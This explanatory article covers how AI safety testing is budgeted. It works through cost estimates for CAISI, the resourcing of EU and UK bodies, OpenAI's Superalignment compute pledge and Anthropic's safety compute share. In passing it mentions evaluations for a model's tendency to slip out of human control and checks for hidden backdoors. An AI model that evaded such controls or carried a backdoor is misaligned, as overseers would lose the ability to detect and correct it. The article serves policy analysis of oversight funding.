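# Safety budgets set below stated requirements in AI development and regulation

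## What a resource ceiling is and what it is measured against

In AI safety, a resource ceiling is a limit on the money, staff, time or computing power (compute) available for safety work, set by someone other than the people doing the work. Such limits matter because AI companies and governments also state publicly what safe development takes. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, promise to test them for dangerous abilities before release. Laws in California and the European Union turn some of those promises into legal duties. The stated requirement is whatever a company, law or official plan sets out as necessary for acceptable safety. The shortfall is the difference between the resources needed to meet that requirement and what the ceiling allows.

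Suppose a company's published rules commit it to test each new model for three dangers before release: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and a tendency to slip out of human control. The testing team calculates that the tests would cost $3 million per danger, or $9 million in all, and take 30 working days. The finance director has given the team $3 million, and the release date leaves 10 working days. The team therefore has a third of the money and time it needs to meet the requirement, a shortfall of $6 million and 20 working days.

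Dollars and days do not add up to a single number, so it is safer to work out the shortfall one resource at a time. If R is the amount of a resource that the requirement needs, and C is the amount that the ceiling allows, then:

shortfall = max(0, R − C)

The formula uses "max" because a surplus of one resource does not make up for a lack of another. A company with idle chips and no biologists still has a shortfall. C is usually a written figure, though outsiders may never see it. Companies sometimes announce part of it, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on controlling future AI. R is always an estimate, and much of the disagreement about whether a budget is adequate arises because people estimate R differently.

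### Safety frameworks and evaluations

Many stated requirements come from frontier safety frameworks, the published rules in which companies tie a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. The frameworks usually set capability thresholds. OpenAI, for example, set one at the point where a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. If the company's tests show that a new model has reached the threshold, it must have adequate safeguards working before it deploys the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

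METR found nine elements that recur across AI companies' safety policies, and a budget is not among them. The policies describe what the companies will assess and how they will respond to the results, but not how much this will cost. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts for the International AI Safety Report, described implementation of these policies as sometimes mixed.

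Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides an evaluation into parts that also help explain its costs. A task is a single problem with a definition of success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader then scores the result. A hundred tasks with ten trials each require a thousand runs, and a single run can be long when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Grading by code is fast and cheap but handles unexpected answers badly. Grading by another AI model is more flexible, but someone has to check it against human judgement. Human experts give the most trusted grades, but they are slow and expensive.

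Testing also requires resources for elicitation, which are easy to overlook. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for instance with better tools, better prompts or extra training. A model that fails a cyberattack test with poor tools may pass it with good ones, so an underfunded evaluation can understate the danger. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison covered elicitation.

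### CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

External evaluators, who work outside the company that built the model, do some of this testing. They may be private, like METR, or public.

CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre and part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its NIST page. It is the industry's main point of contact with the government on testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its budget is about $10 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion piece in Mint.

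The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation. It tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and researches safeguards. It has no regulations to enforce. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (July 2026) reported that the government had moved it to the Cabinet Office in a reorganisation.

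The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. It has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026), and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the office's powers in order of severity. The office can demand documents from a company, evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if necessary), and require corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

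All three bodies also work under resource ceilings. The AI Office, for example, can ask a company whether it gave its testers enough resources, but the office's own staffing depends on the EU budget.

### Compute, skilled staff and time before release

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance with the AI Act. Its section on the most advanced models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, is unusually specific about what testing needs. Signatories promise their evaluators adequate compute, including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as adequate staffing, engineering support and time. The only number is for time, where at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most risks and methods, and the other resources are required only to be "adequate".

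A company's senior executives divide its compute, and safety testing competes for it with training the next model and serving customers. Signatories of the Code promise that their management bodies will oversee the division of compute, money and staff. A public body depends on the compute its government buys or reserves for it. UK AISI, for example, has priority access to Britain's public AI computing programme.

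Skilled staff are scarce in a different way, because funding a post does not guarantee that a qualified person is available to fill it. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate relevant to the risk, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. A company's executives decide how many such people it may hire and at what salary. In a government, the number depends on the appropriation, the money a legislature actually provides, and civil service rules limit the pay. For this reason, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter pressed the Commission to change its recruitment rules. They pointed to UK AISI, which had its own head-hunters, paid technical staff well above the usual government rates and hired faster.

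The developer sets a model's launch date, so an external evaluator doesn't control how much time it has before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to unreleased models remains at the developer's discretion and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. A government can therefore double its testing centre's budget without getting any more time to test.

These resources can replace one another only a little. Extra compute saves time when testers can run a thousand trials at once instead of one after another. It saves much less when the slow part is thinking, as when someone has to read a failed run before anyone can fix the next one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build the software that a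 model needs to work as an agent, or re-run tests that failed.

Compute can also partly replace people, since AI agents can now read test records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an outside investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The human evaluators had too much material to analyze themselves, so they gave substantial parts of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This was only one investigation, and agents are improving quickly, so they may already be better substitutes, but someone still has to judge whether their work is right.

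More time can make up for scarce compute, because a small cluster can work through a long queue. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that a developer may keep changing the model during the last 20 business days before release. In that case, some of the extra time goes into testing a version that nobody will use.

Raising the invented company's testing budget to $9 million would therefore not close the gap. The team could run its existing cyberattack tests in parallel and perhaps finish them in 10 days. But if the biology test did not exist yet, it probably would not be ready by release day.

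### Vacancies, unspent money and caps on training

Three other things look like a resource ceiling from a distance.

A resource ceiling on staff is the number of funded posts, whether or not they are filled. If a company funds 30 safety posts and fills 20, the ceiling is 30, and adding 10 more posts may only produce 10 more vacancies. In July 2026 the EU AI Office had 145 staff and the Commission had proposed another 38, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The 38 were still a request within the 2027 budget procedure, so the posts would have to be funded before anyone could be recruited to fill them. The distinction between a ceiling and a vacancy blurs when posts stay empty because the pay is too low and the hiring manager cannot raise it, since whoever set the pay rules has then in effect limited the number of staff.

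Failing to spend granted money is a separate problem from a low ceiling. Suppose the invented company's team spends only $2 million of its $3 million because a contractor started late. The ceiling is still $3 million and the shortfall is still $6 million, but the team has not done $7 million worth of required testing. Unspent money doesn't prove that a team had plenty, because the money may have come too late to use, or the team may have been unable to move it to where it was needed.

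The last is a legal cap on training compute, which would limit how much computing power a company may use to build a model. A compute ceiling, in the sense used here, limits how much the safety staff may use to examine it. A country could have either without the other. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. This threshold is neither a training cap nor a compute ceiling, because it doesn't limit how much compute anyone may use.

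### Why a shortfall does not prove negligence

A shortfall can shrink without anyone spending more, because the requirement may have been too large. People who write safety rules may ask for more than is needed because they expect someone to cut the request, or because they don't yet know which tests are informative. The Code of Practice makes some allowance for this by letting signatories reuse assessments that are still appropriate and do less for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Suppose that one of the invented company's three sets of tests repeats work on a nearly identical earlier model. Dropping that set cuts the requirement from $9 million to $6 million and halves the shortfall.

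Every budget also has competing uses, some of which are safety work. Compute used for pre-release tests cannot be used to monitor the model after release or to research better safeguards. A minister who funds AI testing takes the money from something else that protects people. Funding less than a stated requirement can therefore be reasonable, and a planner who treats every shortfall as a scandal will have trouble identifying the dangerous ones.

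This defence is weaker for a company than for a public body, since the company usually wrote the requirement itself. If the tests are too expensive, it can openly revise its rules or postpone the release. It is fair to call managers negligent if they knew that the required tests had not been done, released the model anyway and let the public believe the tests had been done. They cannot excuse this by saying that the tests they did run found nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a lack of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, since testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The same report says that, as of February 2026, there was no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable before the model was released.

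## Working out what a safety requirement would cost

The hypothetical company's testers estimated the cost at $3 million per danger, and a finance director would reasonably ask how they got that figure. The usual method is to list the tasks the written requirement implies, estimate the people, compute and days each task needs, and then price them.

Take the duty to find out whether a new model gives meaningful help with biological weapons. Suppose the testers settle on 200 tasks with ten trials each, or 2,000 runs. (How many trials they really need depends on how small a difference they want to detect.) Each run uses $150 of compute, so a full round costs $300,000, and they plan two rounds because the first usually exposes faults in the test itself. Twelve employees work for 30 days at $2,500 a day each, overheads included. An outside laboratory charges $1.2 million for biologists to write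 the tasks and grade the answers, and the testers hold back $300,000 for surprises:

compute $0.6m + staff $0.9m + biologists $1.2m + reserve $0.3m = $3.0m

The schedule has to be estimated separately. Preparing the tasks might take 10 days, the first round 5, reading the results and fixing faults 8, the second round 5, and writing up 2. With unlimited compute, each round might take only one day, but the work would still take 22 days, and the company has 10.

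Because the estimate is itemised, a sceptic can dispute one line of it instead of the whole. If the model works for hours as an agent and a run costs $450, the total rises to $4.2 million. If last year's tasks are still hard enough to be useful, most of the $1.2 million for biologists is not needed.

### The costing of CAISI's duties

The same method works for a public body. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a long list of tasks for CAISI, such as checking foreign models for hidden backdoors and helping to shape international standards, but these recommendations have no legal force. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated the cost of all the recommended tasks that bear on the country's readiness for advanced AI, plus the tasks the Commerce Secretary had announced for CAISI.

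IFP first estimated the cost of one employee at about $350,000 a year. It multiplied a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads. The multiplier comes from NIST's ratio of operating costs to salaries. IFP used this rate for everyone, and acknowledged that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

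IFP then sorted the jobs into four workstreams, which together cost $52 million a year. It also estimated that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million in total. The last column shows what that version would lack.

| Workstream | Annual cost | Implied technical staff | What the $26 million version would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 | Joint work with DARPA, the military research agency; hackathons |
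| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 | Nothing specific: evaluations would be "basic" and standards "baseline" |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 | Frequent, comprehensive testing; most of the help to intelligence agencies and to a planned centre for sharing AI threat reports |
| Distribute findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2m | 29 | Work on AI incident response in industry standards; active protection of AI companies' secrets |
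| Total | $52.0m | 148 | |

The staff numbers in the table come from dividing each cost by the cost of one employee. They are almost exactly whole numbers, so IFP evidently estimated the size of each team and multiplied it by the cost per employee.

The remaining costs are percentages. IFP allowed one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, then 10% for further overheads. On top of that subtotal it added 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. It put the final figure at up to $84 million a year, against a current operating budget of about $15 million, including a loan. Anyone can follow these steps:

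- 148 technical and 15 to 25 support staff cost $57 million to $61 million.
- Adding 10% for overheads gives $63 million to $67 million.
- Adding 18% for contracts and compute gives $74 million to $79 million.

That is $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million, and IFP doesn't explain the difference in its text. But it published a spreadsheet with the full calculation, which is the first place to look for an explanation before defending the $84 million to a budget committee.

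Some of the assumptions are also questionable. The 1.8 multiplier already includes overheads, so the extra 10% may count some of them twice. IFP sets compute as a fraction of payroll, although a test's compute use depends on the number and length of its runs. IFP also expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, which would let the people who built them move to other work. That seems optimistic, because a test stops being informative once every new model passes it. If CAISI has to keep rebuilding its tests, the 70 people in the largest workstream won't be able to move.

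The estimate covers the cost of a year of work by a full staff. It also leaves out how long CAISI would take to recruit 148 specialists and how many weeks it would have with each model before release.

Even the limited version would do a good deal. It would run core tests on new American and foreign models for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack abilities, backdoors and Chinese state propaganda. It would also hold two meetings a year with outside groups and keep a small team in international standards bodies. A legislator could decide from the last column of the table that hackathons can be postponed. The second row is much harder to judge, because "basic" evaluations could mean testing for fewer dangers, running fewer trials or using weaker elicitation.

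### Duties that name no price

IFP could do this because the Action Plan lists actual jobs. Many other safety duties describe the necessary resources only with an adjective. A good test of such wording is whether an inspector with all the records could show that someone had broken the duty.

The EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, does fairly well by this standard. Its promise of "adequate compute budgets" covers long runs and re-runs, so an inspector could ask whether the evaluators had cut runs short, or not repeated a failed test, because the money had run out. That would be good evidence of a breach, but its absence would prove little, since evaluators who expect a small budget plan smaller tests to fit it.

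The rule on staffing is weaker. A company that hires external evaluators may take their word that they have enough staff, and evaluators who want the contract have a reason to say they do. The 20 business days are easy to check, but the Code gives them only as an example, so a company might be able to allow 12 days, though it would have to argue that its case was unusual.

The most useful clause for estimating cost requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. The Code doesn't specify those people's resources, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a company took that group as its likely misuser, it would have a rough minimum for its cyberattack test. Because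 20 business days is much less than several months, it would need more testers or better access for them to match the group's abilities.

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a vaguer promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, commits them to assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for keeping their first five commitments. These include assessing risks throughout a model's life and setting thresholds for intolerable ones. The promise is nearly circular, because the only sign of insufficient resources would be a failure to keep one of the other commitments.

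The companies did promise to be open about how they carry out these commitments, including the one on resources. They may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, but should share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists the details that would make the promise testable: which internal groups and outside bodies are to evaluate the model, what resources and support they have, and how many weeks or months they get. With those details, an outsider could produce a cost estimate like IFP's and compare it with what the company provided.

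Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to give the national authorities that enforce the Act "adequate technical, financial and human resources", according to the European Commission's *Article 70* page. These authorities need enough permanently available staff with a deep understanding of seven areas, including AI technology, cybersecurity, data protection and fundamental rights. A planner can start estimating staff numbers from this requirement. One specialist per area makes seven posts, and cover for holidays and illness could double that, although fewer may be needed if one person knows two areas.

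The article also requires governments to reassess these needs every year and, every two years, to send the Commission a report on their authorities' money and staff, with a judgement of whether both are adequate. Each government therefore judges a budget that it set itself. The Commission passes the reports to a board of member states' representatives, which may make recommendations. The first reports were due by 2 August 2025. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were still behind schedule in naming their authorities a week before that date, and many therefore had no settled authorities to report on.

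When the only standard in a duty is "adequate", the people who must carry it out can estimate the cost themselves and ask whoever controls the budget to accept or reject the estimate. Signatories of the Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, in case the AI Office asks for evidence. Refusing testers two-thirds of what they estimated they need would seem to be a key decision.

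### Setting a share of spending instead

A bottom-up costing works only for jobs that someone can list. It can't give a definite headcount for open-ended research. IFP ran into this limit with testing for backdoors, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. It remarked that CAISI could put many more people on the problem before the extra effort stopped being worthwhile.

The top-down alternative is to reserve a fixed share of a larger budget. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute took the same approach.

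A share of the research budget is easy to announce, and it grows automatically as a company spends more on making its models capable. But it depends heavily on definitions. A company can reach one third by counting the training that makes a chatbot polite as safety work, or by leaving its largest training runs out of the research budget. The amount also has no fixed relation to the work a safety duty requires. Suppose one company spends $300 million a year on research, another spends $6 billion, and their models are equally dangerous. The same tests might cost each of them $9 million, but a third of the budget would be $100 million at one and $2 billion at the other. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had much more than testing in mind, including research on unsolved problems. Their fraction expresses how much priority safety should get, but a testing team can't use it to work out how much money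 to request.

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tried to calculate the right share. Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of human extinction. Spending on safety leaves less to enjoy now, but gives a better chance of being alive later. At the best division:

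s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1%, and δ is the risk itself. V is the value of the person's remaining life, expressed in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. Jones concluded that it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

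For the main results he also had to assume how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending x can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and α governs how quickly the risk falls as x grows. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The baseline case gives no weight to future generations and assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

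On these assumptions, Jones found it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share was 8.3% if the risk started at 0.5%, and 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk. He then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

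These percentages are inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 each. Lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The supposedly best policy therefore costs about four times what it is worth. The cause seems to be a mismatch of time units. The equations include ten years of spending to calculate the risk reduction, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

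If both sides of the comparison cover the same period, the baseline case doesn't justify any spending. Spending a full year's GDP, $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first and most effective dollars would cost more than the benefit they produced. Spread over a decade, the formula's 1.8% of GDP becomes 0.18% a year, which is still about $56 billion a year for the United States.

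A larger risk would restore the case for heavy spending. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, a year's GDP would buy a reduction worth $125,000 per person. So the case depends almost entirely on how big the risk is and how much of it money can remove, and nobody has measured either. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, admired the paper's boldness but noted "huge uncertainty" about its parameters. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks. They may well be right even if Jones's percentages are too high.

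Even a correct national share would be of little use to someone drawing up a budget for CAISI. At IFP's rate, $310 billion would pay about 890,000 employees, far more people than know how to test a frontier model. Jones's method can help a government decide whether AI risk deserves millions or billions, but not which jobs to fund or how many people each one needs.

### Checking whether a requirement is inflated

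Even without expecting a cut, a group that campaigns for an agency has a reason to describe the agency's duties generously and so overstate what it requires. IFP was one of 26 signatories of an April 2026 letter urging Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). For its estimate, IFP consulted members of leading AI evaluation organisations, which do the kind of work that a larger CAISI might pay for. These interests are a good reason to check the $84 million figure, though they don't show that it is wrong.

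Companies tend to have the opposite incentive. If a developer never estimates the cost of its safety framework, no one can show that its budget falls short. This may be one reason METR found no budget among the common elements of such frameworks. IFP's figure may also be too low, because IFP assumes that other departments will share the cost of some tests, such as those for chemical and nuclear weapons.

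One way to check an estimate is to compare it with another for the same job. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS 2025) that CAISI would cost $59.2 million a year: $342,000 for each of 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for compute. Its cost per employee is nearly the same as IFP's because both organisations multiplied a salary near the top of the federal scale by 1.8. Their compute budgets are also close, but IFP's ratios imply more than 160 staff and less than $7 million for contracts. The two therefore disagree about how many people CAISI needs and how much work it should buy from outside, and a budget committee could usefully question both about that.

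Comparisons between countries are rougher. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, UK AISI began with £100 million and the EU AI Office with €46.5 million. However, only the EU body has a law to enforce. IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same fraction of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a given model costs about the same whichever government does it.

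Staffing targets are also hard to judge without a list of the jobs to be done. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The chairs' statement doesn't break its targets down by task, so a finance ministry that offered 60 people could not tell from it which work would be left undone.

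It also helps to give a range instead of a single total and to explain which assumptions change it. IFP's published ratios give about $68 million without the extra 10% for overheads and with the fewest support staff. They give about $89 million with the 10%, the most support staff and compute that costs three times as much. Halving the team of 70 that would build evaluations and standards cuts about $18 million, nearly as much as changing the other three assumptions combined, so the size of that team deserves most of the scrutiny.

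The most revealing check is to ask for a list of the specific work each lower budget would drop. An author who has padded the estimate will struggle to name anything important. An agency that fears a cut may offer up its most popular work first as a bargaining move, so it is worth asking for the reasons behind the order. IFP's $26 million version is a good start, but it is least specific about the most expensive workstream. A useful list for that workstream would name the tests that CAISI could build with $60 million, $40 million and $26 million, and the dangers that would go untested at each level.

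## Measuring what an AI company gives its safety work

Working out a shortfall takes both an itemised estimate of the requirement and the budget ceiling. AI companies seldom publish the ceiling, and when they publish anything, it is usually a percentage. To use that figure, a planner has to find out what it is a percentage of, what period it covers, which work counts as safety, and who can refuse a request. OpenAI's best-known safety pledge left all of this unclear.

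### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and hoped to solve the problem within four years. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intent), led the team. OpenAI called the team its main bet in basic research but also expected many other teams to contribute.

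Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

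These people spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But after he resigned, Leike made the same complaint under his own name, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources disagreed only about when the shortage started. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said that the team had lacked compute from the beginning. The team published some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

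Later in 2024, OpenAI said in a letter answering questions from US senators that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period". It added that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company and that OpenAI was still keeping it.

The 2023 announcement supports part of this, since OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem and not to one team. But the problem was controlling superintelligent systems, and the announcement described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models safer and prevent misuse. If compute used for those existing efforts also counts toward the 20%, the company could keep its pledge while adding very little compute for safety.

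A 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary in the newsletter Tech Brew. Tech Brew doesn't specify whether that is a percentage of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of a total that kept growing.

### What 20% of 2023 compute amounts to

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The choice matters a lot because AI companies add compute quickly.

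Suppose that OpenAI's total compute triples every year, and that the compute it had secured by July 2023 equals its total for the first year. (The tripling is only an assumption, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.) If alignment work gets p% of the 2023 amount in year n, then:

share of that year's total = p / 3^(n − 1)

| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
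|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of 2023 compute every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of 2023 compute every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of 2023 compute for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Many people understood the pledge as the top row describes it. Tech Brew describes it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and the senators asked about 20% of its computing resources. Over four years, the top row comes to 40 times as much compute as either of the bottom two rows. That reading is wrong because the words "to date" tie the pledge to the compute of July 2023. The gap would be smaller if compute grew more slowly, but it would not close. If total compute only doubled every year, a fixed 20% of the 2023 amount would still fall to 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

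The word "secured" is also vague. It could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, in which case the 2023 amount was more than the company could run at the time.

The team's reported 1% to 2% is well below the first-year figure in the top three rows, but it is consistent with the bottom one. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on the most lenient interpretation OpenAI has not yet missed a deadline. But compute delivered late in that period would not have helped the researchers, who needed chips in 2023 and 2024 and whose team lasted less than a year.

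### Who approves requests for compute

A team's written budget is only part of what it can get when executives can add to its allocation between budget rounds. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, an early 2026 Financial Times report that appeared in The Irish Times, described how researchers at OpenAI applied to top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, often got nothing or too little to test their ideas.

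One of the refusals went to Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data. People close to him said that the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff. He left in January 2026. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly thought Tworek's approach was less promising than the company's existing one. A refusal can reflect an honest scientific disagreement, so someone judging a safety budget should ask for the reasons for refusals as well as their number.

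Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still made up most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Chen and the employees could both be right, because a company can spend most of its compute on long-term research and still turn away people outside its main line of work. Neither side gave a figure for safety. Many of the complaints concerned image and video generation, so the reporting is better evidence of how OpenAI allots compute than of how it treats safety teams.

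Under a system like this, a team's compute limit can depend on who is asking. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Several of them said he played no part in directing the team after November 2023.

Someone inside a company can work out the real limit on its safety testing from its records. Suppose a company gives its safety testers 200,000 GPU-hours a quarter (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip). The testers ask for another 100,000 to repeat some failed tests, and the research director grants 20,000. Their limit for that quarter is 220,000 GPU-hours. If all the repeats were necessary, the testers are 80,000 GPU-hours short.

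Refused requests make good evidence because each one has a date, a size and a purpose. A lack of refusals is harder to interpret, since people who expect a refusal may stop asking. A reviewer should also ask the testers what they would have requested if they had expected to get it. The reviewer could also ask whether anyone can take chips back mid-quarter, for instance when customer demand jumps.

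### Which computing counts as safety work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for the public to follow, including how a developer divides its compute. In a sample week, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research done by AI itself, the share was 12%. If that research is part of the total, safety's share of the rest must have been below 6%. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the week as 13–20 July and lists alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model)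 as examples of safety work.

The 6% figure may understate Anthropic's safety effort. Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also noted that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. But the figure covers only one week, so a big training run could lower the share and a round of pre-release tests could raise it. The sample also predates the staff and compute moved to safety since August 2026.

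The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the chips used to answer customers' questions. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, omitted this qualification, putting the figure at 6% to 12% of the company's "computing resources" and describing the purpose as safety monitoring. A reader of the report would think that Anthropic uses more compute for a narrower purpose than it does.

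Suppose the invented company uses 10 million GPU-hours in a quarter:

- 5 million serve customers.
- 4.25 million make its models more capable.
- 0.25 million go to safety tests and safety research.
- 0.5 million go to mixed work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, which makes it both safer and easier to sell.

| What the company counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
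|---|---|---|
| Safety work only | 2.5% | 5% |
| Safety and mixed work | 7.5% | 15% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these four percentages. The New Yorker's detail about the oldest hardware matters because a share of hours doesn't account for chip speed. If the safety team's chips run at half the speed of everyone else's, its 2.5% of the hours is only about 1.3% of the computing done.

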